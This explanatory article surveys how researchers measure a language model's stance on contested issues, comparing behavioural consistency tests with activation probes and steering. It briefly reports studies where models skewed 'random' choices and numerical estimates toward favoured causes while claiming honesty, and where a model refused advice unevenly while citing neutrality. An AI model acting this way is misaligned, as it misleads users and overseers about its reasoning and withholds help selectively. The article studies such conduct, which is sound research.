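# Behavioural Consistency Tests and Internal Representations as Measures of a Language Model's Stance

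## How a stance is measured from answers and from activations

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about issues on which reasonable people differ, from student debt to vaccination certificates. A model's stance on such an issue is the side it takes, or how strongly it favours one option, under a stated method of measurement. The definition includes the method because researchers use two families of methods, which can give different results for the same model and question.

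To measure a stance from behaviour, a researcher asks a question in many wordings, orders and formats and checks whether the answers agree. This requires only the ability to send prompts, so it works on any model with a public interface. Representational measures use activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, which a researcher can record or alter. They require access to the model itself, which in practice limits them to open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions but could examine the internals of only three.

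The dispute between the two approaches is largely about prediction. Developers and users often change models by giving them new instructions or by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. A good measure of stance should indicate what the model will do after such a change. Whether answers or activations do this better is an empirical question, and answering it requires some care in interpreting each measure.

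### From a prompt to an answer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a language model processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The vector that each layer revises and passes to the next is called the residual stream. Within each layer, a component called attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the last token of a prompt can therefore draw on the whole question, so researchers often measure activations there.

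After the final layer, the model converts the last vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then gives each token i a probability of e^(z_i), where z_i is its logit, divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A researcher can therefore measure the model's behaviour on a multiple-choice question about student debt either by letting it answer several times and counting the results, or by reading the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" directly. The main difference, according to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that sampled answers vary from run to run, while the probabilities for a given prompt stay fixed apart from small numerical differences. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions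 Do Language Models Reflect?*, applied the probability method to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They kept the probabilities of the answer letters, set refusals aside, and rescaled the rest to sum to one.

### Measuring from answers

The simplest test is a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two options. Pradhan and colleagues asked each model each question six times, varied the order of the options, and treated the option the model picked more often as its baseline position. They dropped the 13 of 1,320 model-question pairs in which the six answers split evenly.

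Forced choice can show whether a model that gives no verdict has an unstated opinion or no opinion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B both gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies to users on public policy. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. But forced choice can also make a model appear to take a side when it has no opinion. A model that answered each question six times at random would split three to three only 31% of the time, so a majority rule would credit it with a position on the other 69% of questions. The study found few even splits, which suggests that such false positions were rare, but a single forced answer per question could not have shown this.

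A Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", measures the strength of a stance as well as its direction. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four open-weight models to rate 239 policy statements from 1 to 7. They sampled 30 ratings per prompt and converted each rating d to a score from −1 to 1 using (d − 4)/3. They counted a model as having a clear leaning only if the 95% confidence interval of its average score was entirely outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1.

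Consistency tests show whether a model's answer stays the same when the question is asked differently. The mildest test repeats the same prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance, which gives a baseline for judging any later change. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports giving eight models a 119-item questionnaire ten times. On average, a model's answers disagreed with each other 13% of the time and with other models' answers 22% of the time, but the rate of self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A ten-point change after a new prompt would therefore be much stronger evidence that the prompt affected the answers for Claude Opus 5 than for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

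Paraphrase tests change the wording of a question, and the same set of answers can get different scores depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a model agrees with a proposal under four of six wordings and disagrees under two. If consistency is the share of wordings that give the majority answer, it is 4/6, or 0.67. If the researcher instead compares every wording with every other, 7 of the 15 pairs match, and consistency is 0.47. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses an original question and five paraphrases and counts the different answers, which here would be two. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a non-determinism rate as the fraction of questions that receive at least two different answers, so this question would count towards that rate.

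A model that agrees with everything can also score high on paraphrases. Huang and colleagues guarded against this with rewrites that reverse the meaning. A model that agrees that event organisers should be able to request vaccination certificates ought to disagree that they should not be able to. Their flip rate is the proportion of pairs in which the two answers contradict each other. It excludes pairs in which either answer lacks a clear leaning, so a model can lower its flip rate just by becoming vaguer.

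They also split the variation in ratings into three sources: the statement, the wording and chance. In the test that changed statements from active to passive voice, ratings from Gemma-3-4B, the smallest Gemma model, typically differed on the seven-point scale by about 2.1 points between two statements, 1.1 points between two wordings of one statement, and 0.3 points between two samples of one prompt. Changing the grammar therefore changed the rating about half as much as changing the policy.

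A model can pass a paraphrase test but fail an order test, which swaps the answer options. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured which questions a model gives way on when a user presses an opinion. It measured agreement by split-half reliability, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between results from two halves of the data. For one version of the open model OLMo-3 7B, reliability was 0.92 between two wordings of the user's opinion but −0.01, meaning no agreement, between the two answer orders.

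Most of the studies rely on correlation. A Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together; Spearman's version, ρ, uses only their rank order. Both ignore a constant gap, so if every answer in the second list is one point higher than in the first, the correlation is still perfect. Small shifts on many items can likewise change a questionnaire's total score while the correlation stays high. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to 62 political items correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 between the official wording and a paraphrase. Yet with the official wording, changing the language shifted the economic score of GPT-3.5, an older model, by 2.1 points, and with the paraphrase that shift disappeared.

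### Measuring from activations

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses a hypothetical model whose activations have two. A researcher gives the model many prompts, records the activation at the last token of each, and sorts the activations by whether the model went on to agree or disagree. The average activation is (3, 1) for "agree" and (1, 3) for "disagree".

Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference-of-means direction, v = (2, −2). The midpoint between the averages is (2, 2). A linear probe is a rule that turns an activation h into a single score,

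score = w·h + b,

where w is a direction, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With w = v, the midpoint scores 2×2 − 2×2 = 0, so b can be zero. A new activation of (2.5, 2) scores 2×2.5 − 2×2 = +1, which falls on the "agree" side.

The two averages score +4 and −4, so the new activation's score of +1 places it a quarter of the way from the midpoint to a typical "agree". This score is a position along a line, not a probability of agreeing, and it is not on the same scale as the consistency of 0.67. The consistency measures how one set of wordings affected the output, but not why, while the score describes a single activation under one wording and does not show what the model will print.

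There are other ways to choose w. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compare the difference of means with a discriminant that gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted w and b by regression. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to estimate how much it favoured each task, and fitted a probe to 4,000 of these estimates. On tasks not used for fitting, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's preferences.

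The usual measure for yes-or-no labels is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random "agree" example scores higher than a random "disagree" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Like correlation, the AUC stays the same when a constant is added to every score, even if b in the small example were 5 and the typical "disagree" activation scored +1. A probe with an excellent AUC can therefore put a model on the wrong side of a question if its threshold is badly set.

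An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about the answer, but not that the model uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers intervene in one of three ways.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv. With α = −0.5, the activation (2.5, 2) becomes (1.5, 3) and its score drops from +1 to −3. If the model now disagrees, the direction affects the output. Gilg and colleagues added their direction at one task and subtracted it at the other. Varying the strength moved the model's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to compute a steering vector, which is to fill in answer "A" in one copy of a question and "B" in another, record the activation at the answer in each, and average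 the differences over many questions.

Ablation subtracts the activation's component along v instead of adding to it. The researcher rescales v to a vector u of length one and replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which changes (2.5, 2) to (2.25, 2.25) and brings the score to zero. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, do this at every layer and token, because later layers may otherwise rebuild the removed component. If the answer stays the same after ablation, it did not depend on that direction alone.

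In activation patching, which does not require a direction, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and observes the output. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that activation is enough to produce the difference between the two answers. To study stance, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the run on an original policy statement into the run on its rewrite, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original spread of ratings this restored. Patching middle-to-late layers restored the most. This shows where the stance can be restored, but the wording may have affected it in earlier layers.

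The best direction for reading a concept from a model's activations can also differ from the best direction for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment, matching the side effects of each intervention on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. A good probe is therefore not automatically a good steering vector, and each result needs its own checks, including random control directions and predictors that use only the words of the prompt.

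### Advance forecasts and concurrent readings

Many studies describe a probe as predicting behaviour, which can mean two things. An advance forecast uses only measurements taken before the model is given a new prompt or fine-tuned. A concurrent reading uses measurements taken after that change but before the model answers.

Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt and found that their probe's readings correlated at about 0.95 with the resulting shifts in the model's choices. This shows that the probe follows the model's preferences as they change. But they took the activations with the instruction already in the prompt, so this method could not predict the effect of an instruction not yet written. Such concurrent readings can still be used for monitoring. Lambert describes monitors that score the last token of a prompt for a trait such as flattery and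 raise an alarm before the reply begins.

Forecasts made before training have been rarer and weaker. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, recorded how base models represented 66 values and used the similarities between these representations to forecast how training on one value would affect the others. The forecasts correlated with the outcome at 0.45, against 0.05 for a comparison of the values' written descriptions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a set of training data and added the average to the model's activations before any training on that data. For one dataset, they forecast that the model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4%, and after training it did so 30.0% of the time. For another, they forecast that it would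 name Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 22.0% of the time, but after training it did so 98.4% of the time.

Behaviour can also be used to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied spillover, a change in one trait caused by prompting or training that targeted another. They instructed a model to show a trait and recorded which other traits changed. Forecasts of the spillover from fine-tuning based on these changes scored 0.58, while forecasts based on fine-tuning other models on the same trait scored 0.71. Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.45 comes from different traits, models and outcomes, so the higher 0.58 does not show that behaviour is the better predictor.

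### The model's own stance and its knowledge of other people's

A model trained on much of the internet can describe what conservatives, vegetarians or economists tend to think. That knowledge is not a stance, but a careless measurement will count it as one. To separate the two, Santurkar and colleagues recorded each model's default answers with no added context, and separately its answers when told to pretend to be, for instance, a Democrat. They also denied that models have opinions of their own, and took the answers to reflect the people who shaped the model. Researchers can measure a stance without settling that point, but they have to specify whether the prompt asks for the model's answer or somebody else's.

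A small change of wording can turn a question about the model's own view into a question about other people's views. According to *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), asking a model to map the range of existing opinions suppressed its own stated position as thoroughly as asking what experts agree on. Answers to a set of paraphrases that mixes "what do you think?" with "what do people think?" will therefore look inconsistent, partly because the questions ask for different things.

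Probes have a similar problem, because they learn whatever their labels record. If the labels record which party would endorse a statement, the probe learns a direction for recognising party positions. A probe can find the model's own side only if the labels come from the model's own choices. Pradhan and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the user's view matched the side the model had taken when forced to choose. In Ministral 14B, which almost always agreed with users' political views, the probe still recovered the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

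A model's "own" stance needs a definition, because models can play characters whose preferences differ from the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues found that the preferences of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively, at −0.15, with those of the default assistant. Researchers usually treat the answers given with no persona in the prompt as the model's own.

Suppose the imaginary model prints "agree" under four wordings and "disagree" under two, while a sound probe reads "agree" under all six. On the behavioural view, the stance is the four-to-two pattern of answers, and the probe matters only insofar as it helps predict further answers. On the internal view, the model holds one position throughout, and two of the wordings kept it from reaching the output. On the view that a model has several stances, the probe and the answers measure different things, each tied to its own kind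 of prompt or task, and the model has no single position that either could measure correctly.

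## The case for measuring stance by behaviour

On the behavioural view, a model's stance is a pattern in what it does. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* defines a model as believing a claim to the extent that treating the model as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in the full human sense, and it does not mention activations.

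In practice, a chatbot affects its users through its answers, advice and refusals, so an internal leaning that changed none of these would make no difference to them. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about preferences, which it says would be "merely a curious phenomenon" if they did not drive behaviour. Measuring behaviour also requires no access to a model's parameters, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep private for their strongest models. A journalist or regulator can therefore study only those models' replies.

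A single reply cannot establish a model's stance. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) argue that a position is probably embedded in a model if its answers stay the same when the prompt changes but its meaning does not, and reverse when the meaning is reversed. At the time, many survey answers from language models could not meet this standard.

### Order and label bias, and the tests that followed

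In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, varying which answer each letter stood for. They then calculated each model's "A-bias", which is its average probability of choosing "A" across the different orders, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. An unbiased model would score zero. Every model showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

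Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 90% whatever the question. With "male" listed first, it seems to describe a population that is 90% male, and with "female" first, one that is 90% female. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but the model then gives 50% to each option on every two-option question. The base models in the study came close to this. After averaging, their normalised entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i divided by log k, was about 1 on every question, so they spread their probability almost evenly over the k options. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

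This result also cast doubt on comparisons between models and social groups, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had found base models closest to Americans who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. In the polls they used, these groups' answers were the most evenly split within their categories of income, ideology and religion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in large opinion surveys as in census questions, which are a weak test of opinion because a model has no sex or health insurance to report.

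Recent models are steadier. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports 33 answers to each question from each model, 21 with the options in one order and 12 in the other. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of model-question pairs, and the average bias towards the first option was 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was an exception. It leaned 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when restating its view openly and 23.3 points towards the last-listed one in a yes-or-no question, so no single correction would work for both formats. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a hosted interface, because telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias.

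However, permuting the options does not help with a preference for the word "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that current models can still have extreme preferences for "yes" or "no". Detecting these preferences requires statements with reversed meanings.

Ceron and colleagues built ProbVAA, a dataset of 239 policy statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries find a party that shares their views. Each statement comes with three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite that reverses the meaning without adding "not". The researchers used six different instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels in each, and sampled 30 answers per prompt. They counted a statement as reliable if the model's sampled answers had a clear majority, stayed on the same side under paraphrase and swapped labels,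 and changed sides under negation and reversal. They used only statements that passed all five tests to assess a model's politics.

If order bias makes a model always pick the first label, the model fails the label test on every statement, so this filter assigns it no political stance, whereas averaging would have made it look moderate.

The study tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally more reliable. The largest, Llama-2-70B, was about as consistent on paraphrases as six students who answered a sample of the statements. Its Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.89, against 0.90 for the students. On negations, where the ideal score is −1, the model scored −0.36 and the students −0.69. The two smallest models did no better than random answers on reversed statements. Some of these failures may reflect poor comprehension,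 since a model that overlooks a "not" will contradict itself even if its position is firm.

On the statements that passed, the models agreed most with left-leaning parties. The larger ones also favoured law-and-order policies and took no clear side on migration, so Ceron and colleagues attributed political biases to them, but not a consistent worldview. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* later added grammatical rewrites to the dataset.

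### Argument, repetition and invitation

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Testing Conviction*, tested whether models keep their positions when someone argues with them. They gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz. Eight models leaned left. Four leaned right, some because the researchers had fine-tuned them on partisan data. The models replied in free text, and the researchers used a separate classifier to determine whether each reply agreed with the statement. They then presented each statement again with arguments for or against it, written by another model. They called a position "true" if it stayed the same and "performative" if it changed.

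On this test, the left-leaning models kept about 48% of their positions and the right-leaning models about 58%. The study's headline figures of 95% and 89% are much higher because they use a different measure. The researchers repeated the test with instructions to answer as a left-wing person and as a right-wing person. They counted a model as consistent on a topic if it held a position against argument in at least one of the three settings and never held opposite positions in different settings. The best left-leaning model was consistent on 95% of topics and the best right-leaning model on 89%, while the lowest scores were around 60%.

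That condition is lenient, because a topic would pass 59% of the time even if the four possible labels (left or right, held or dropped) were random and equally likely. The figures for contradictions are better evidence of stability. With random labels, a model would hold opposite positions on 28% of topics, but no model did so on more than 16%. Telling a model to play the other side therefore rarely produced an opposite position that withstood argument.

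Kabir and colleagues could also identify some fragile positions in advance. They sampled ten replies to each statement, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups, which is high when the replies are spread over many meanings. Positions with higher entropy were more likely to change under argument, and entropy predicted these changes with an AUC above 0.6 for most models and up to 0.78. One version of this measure needs only the text of the replies, so it also works on closed models. They also tried to use activations to tell sincere answers from role-played ones, but accuracy was only 46% for left-leaning models and 63% for right-leaning ones. From this and similar checks they concluded that models have no internal ideological beliefs, but the failure of a few detectors is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

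Asking the same question again is a milder test. The main survey in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* has 42 questions with 119 positions in total, on subjects such as human nature and the source of morality, and it shuffles the options each time. For all eight models, a model's repeated answers differed from each other less often than they differed from other models' answers (13% against 22% on average). This is the minimum needed to speak of one model's worldview.

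A shorter questionnaire in the same study covers whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Paraphrasing all 18 items changed the models' scores by an average of only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Context had a larger effect. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for others shifted more than half of the positions on the main survey. This is compatible with the behavioural view, since a pattern of behaviour can include how answers change with context. But answers collected without a system prompt describe the model only in that condition.

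A model can also be consistent because it never takes a side. To address this, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* asks models 104 questions, each in five phrasings. One phrasing asks what experts generally hold, and another asks for the model's personal position. Two other models label each sentence of the reply as reporting a view or taking one. The main measure of flexibility is how much the share of stance-taking sentences rises when the question asks for a personal position. The rise was 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.55 for Gemma-3-27B. The study measures consistency separately, as agreement in the model's overall side across three phrasings that allow it to take one.

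The more consistent models were not reliably more flexible. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most consistent of the eight models but only moderately flexible, while Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 were among the most flexible but had below-average consistency. Eight models are too few to show that the two properties are independent, and some of the inconsistency may be due to chance because each prompt received only one reply. Still, the test shows a weakness in ordinary paraphrase tests, which a model can pass by giving the same balanced summary every time. Explicitly inviting the model to take a side helps to distinguish such a model from one with a firm position.

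All 104 questions are in English, and ProbVAA also tested its models in English translation. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined political text from 11 models in 16 languages and found that language accounted for five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A model that passes every English test may therefore lean differently in another language. Some apparent inconsistency also comes from the measurement. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free-text replies and traced some of the disagreements to the difficulty of labelling the free text.

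### Whether stated preferences predict later behaviour

A survey of stances is more useful if it predicts something besides the answers to similar surveys. Slama and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this with five unnamed frontier models and 72 entities a user might donate to. They asked each model which entity it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, repeated every comparison five times, and ranked the entities from its choices. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. They then measured several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations, without instructing the models to act on any preference.

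| Behaviour | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation for an entity | Two models more accurate for preferred entities, one less accurate, two no relationship |
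| Completing multi-step research and hacking tasks to win a donation | No significant difference in any model |

The correlations are highest but also least surprising for donation advice, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. This makes the donation advice close to another consistency test. The refusals are stronger evidence because refusing is a different kind of behaviour, which the preference questions did not cover. Refusals also affect users, who may get help with one charity and not another without knowing why.

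On the reading questions, some models showed a real but very small effect. The model with the strongest positive relationship answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred. The multi-step ("agentic") tasks provide weaker evidence than the table may suggest, because Slama and colleagues compared only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities for each model. They warn that they could have missed a small effect.

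They suggest two explanations for the weak results on tasks. Training to be helpful may push a model to do its best whoever benefits. Preferences could then still show up where helpfulness gives less guidance. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to order a list but too weak to change how hard a model works. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

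In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. In GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the supposedly random choices tended to follow the stated preferences. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which is a reason not to generalise from the null result on agentic tasks.

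The same study shows why behavioural researchers do not rely only on what a model says about its motives. In one test, a user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive money if the figure fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often revised their estimates until the good cause would benefit, while repeatedly stating that they were giving an honest figure. Betley and colleagues detected the bias without access to activations, by switching which side of the threshold led to the donation and comparing the estimates.

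How well self-reports predict behaviour depends on the question and the setting. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and then tasks on risk-taking, honesty and giving way to others. When both were in the same conversation, answers to questions about the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.40 on average, while broad personality traits had correlations near zero. For giving way to others, the correlation fell sharply when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. This suggests the models had been following their earlier answers, which were still in the prompt. This objection does not apply to the donation study, because it measured preferences and behaviour separately.

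A model's choices can be a better guide to its behaviour than its statements. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models expressed more concern for others and the environment when asked about their priorities than they showed in strategic games, but their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another. This supports sampling the kind of behaviour one wants to predict and relying less on general questionnaires.

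### What a consistent answer leaves undetermined

Suppose a model opposes rent caps in every wording and order, and keeps opposing them when a user argues back. It may have something like a belief that rent caps do harm, which would also affect how it drafted a housing plan. Or it may have learned a narrower rule for answering survey-style questions, which would not affect other tasks. If the model always declines to take a side, it may have no leaning, or training in neutrality may be hiding one.

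Developers can train models directly for consistency. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports training the open model Qwen3-14B to respond consistently to contrasting political requests. Afterwards, it had the highest average score of any model in the comparison, and its scores varied least between prompt templates. Such a score shows that the training worked, but is weak evidence of whether the model would favour one side in a task that the training did not cover.

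A model's claims of neutrality can hide a preference from anyone who reads its refusals one at a time. In the donation study, one model cited neutrality in 87% to 94% of its refusals to give advice, whether it ranked the entities high or low. But it refused more often for the entities it ranked low.

A behaviourist can reply that further behavioural tests exposed this preference, and that the same approach works for the rent-cap example. If a belief differs from a survey-answering rule, the two should lead to different behaviour somewhere, perhaps when the model drafts the housing plan, and researchers can test for that. If they led to the same behaviour on every prompt and task, the distinction would make no difference to users. The fact that training produced a stance doesn't count against it either, since training produced everything else the model does.

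This reply is strongest when researchers can test the situations that matter. But they can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, a possibility Slama and colleagues raise about their own study. Fine-tuning is a harder case, because two models that give identical answers today could respond differently to the same training. Earlier behaviour can predict some of those effects, but the relevant difference may not show up in any answer before training begins. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* defines belief by behaviour, yet it recommends looking inside models to find out whether their stated positions correspond to representations that guide what they do in other contexts.

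## The case for measuring stance inside the model

On the internal view, a model's answer is a poor measure of its stance because other influences also shape the answer. A model that leans towards rent caps may still choose "disagree" because that option came first. It may side with a landlord because its training rewarded politeness, or take no side because its developer trained it to be neutral. If the leaning is present in the activations before these influences take effect, a probe there should give a less distorted reading. The reading should also apply to untested situations, provided the model uses the same representation in them.

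Researchers who look inside models often do so because they consider a model's answers weak evidence of its stance. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, probed activations because earlier work had found mismatches between models' responses and their internal states. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, note that prompts easily change political answers and propose measuring "ideological depth", the robustness and complexity of a model's internal political representations. A model's apparent stance can also vary with the set of questions used. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), the positions of nine models on a Swiss voter questionnaire did not predict how they leaned on 48 real referendums (ρ = −0.25). A behaviourist would respond by asking about the referendums directly, while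 researchers who study internal representations hope to find something that both sets of answers depend on.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue on philosophical grounds in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that internal evidence is a better guide than behaviour to what a model believes, even though behaviour has served well for people. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, because people want to win. This may not work for a model, which cannot collect its winnings and may not want money. But researchers can record a model's activations, change them and rerun the model from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a human brain. Part of their argument is out of date. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models do no long-term planning and only output text, but models now carry out long tasks as agents, which gives researchers much more behaviour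 to observe.

### Finding and checking a political direction

To find a political direction, a researcher needs examples with known political labels. Hu and colleagues use pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements and extract a direction from the activations in three ways, including taking the first principal component (the line along which the activations vary most) and fitting a linear probe to the left and right labels. There is some evidence that a line is a reasonable model of the data. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined two open models at layer 28 and found that left, centre and right texts on globalisation and the economy fell roughly in that order along one direction.

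Each activation contains so many numbers that a probe can fit its training examples by chance. Researchers therefore test the probe on people or texts it has not seen, and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels. A stricter test is to apply the probe, without retraining, to a different kind of input.

Steering needs a control too, because any large enough change to a model's activations can disturb its output. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers models along a direction for positive or negative feeling, and also along random directions scaled to the same length. If the random directions change the output just as much, the effect can't be attributed to what the original direction represents.

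### Three studies of political directions

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) looked for a liberal–conservative direction by having models imitate American politicians. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) used Kim, Evans and Schein's method to test whether such directions affect other political tasks. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) searched for a partisan direction in a model's activations on politicians' tweets.

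| | Kim and colleagues | Zhang | Tam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Voting scores of 552 US politicians | The same kind of voting scores | Author's party for 190,491 tweets |
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Location | Attention heads; the best were in layers 15, 16 and 24 | The 8 to 96 best-fitting attention heads; main text gives no layers | Residual stream, layer 18 |
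| Held-out accuracy | Rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 | Not given in the main text | AUC of 0.935 |
| Steering effect | Correlation of 0.38 to 0.61 between steering strength and slant | Strong on judging bias, weak or reversed on simulated votes | Changes in stance, tone and sources, shown by examples |

Kim and colleagues took their labels from DW-NOMINATE, which uses votes in Congress to place politicians on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They asked each model for a statement by a named politician, started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the output of every attention head. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. They fitted a separate probe to each head using half the politicians and tested it on the other half. With shuffled labels, the correlation was only about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes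 did no better overall.

Much of this accuracy could come from party membership. If two parties of equal size do not overlap on the scale, a probe that separates them perfectly but ranks the members of each party at random would still score 0.75. The higher scores suggest that the probes also detected some differences within parties.

The probes might also have relied on voting scores that the models had memorised along with politicians' names. To test this, Kim and colleagues had the models imitate 400 news outlets, which have no voting record, and applied the same probes without retraining. The readings, averaged over the best 32 attention heads, correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. This is good evidence that the direction represents political slant in general, not only in Congress.

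In the steering test, the researchers steered the best heads left or right while the models completed sentences beginning "Regarding [issue], I believe that". GPT-4o then rated the statements. Its ratings of a sample had already closely matched those of ten people. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. It worked in the early to middle layers but had almost no effect in the middle to last ones, which fits the claim that the political slant of a text forms before the final choice of words.

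Tam's results also offer some evidence, though weaker than it appears, that a model contains political information its answers leave out. When asked directly for the party of a tweet's author, Llama-3.1-8B was right 64.4% of the time, while the probe separated the parties with an AUC of 0.935. These figures are not comparable, because the probe learned from labelled tweets and because, as Tam notes, the many tweets with no political content lower accuracy more than AUC.

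Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts. Steered left, it continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal insurance, and steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". But it opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, citing different authorities. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, leftward steering produced a warning of a "grave threat" to democracy, with an apparently invented attribution to Barack Obama. Rightward steering produced an argument that the constitution allows more judges. In these examples, the direction seems to control whose voice the model imitates at least as much as which policy it supports. Tam does not report how many of the 150 answers changed sides. Removing the direction also had uneven effects, and the continuation about Medicare for All still sounded conservative.

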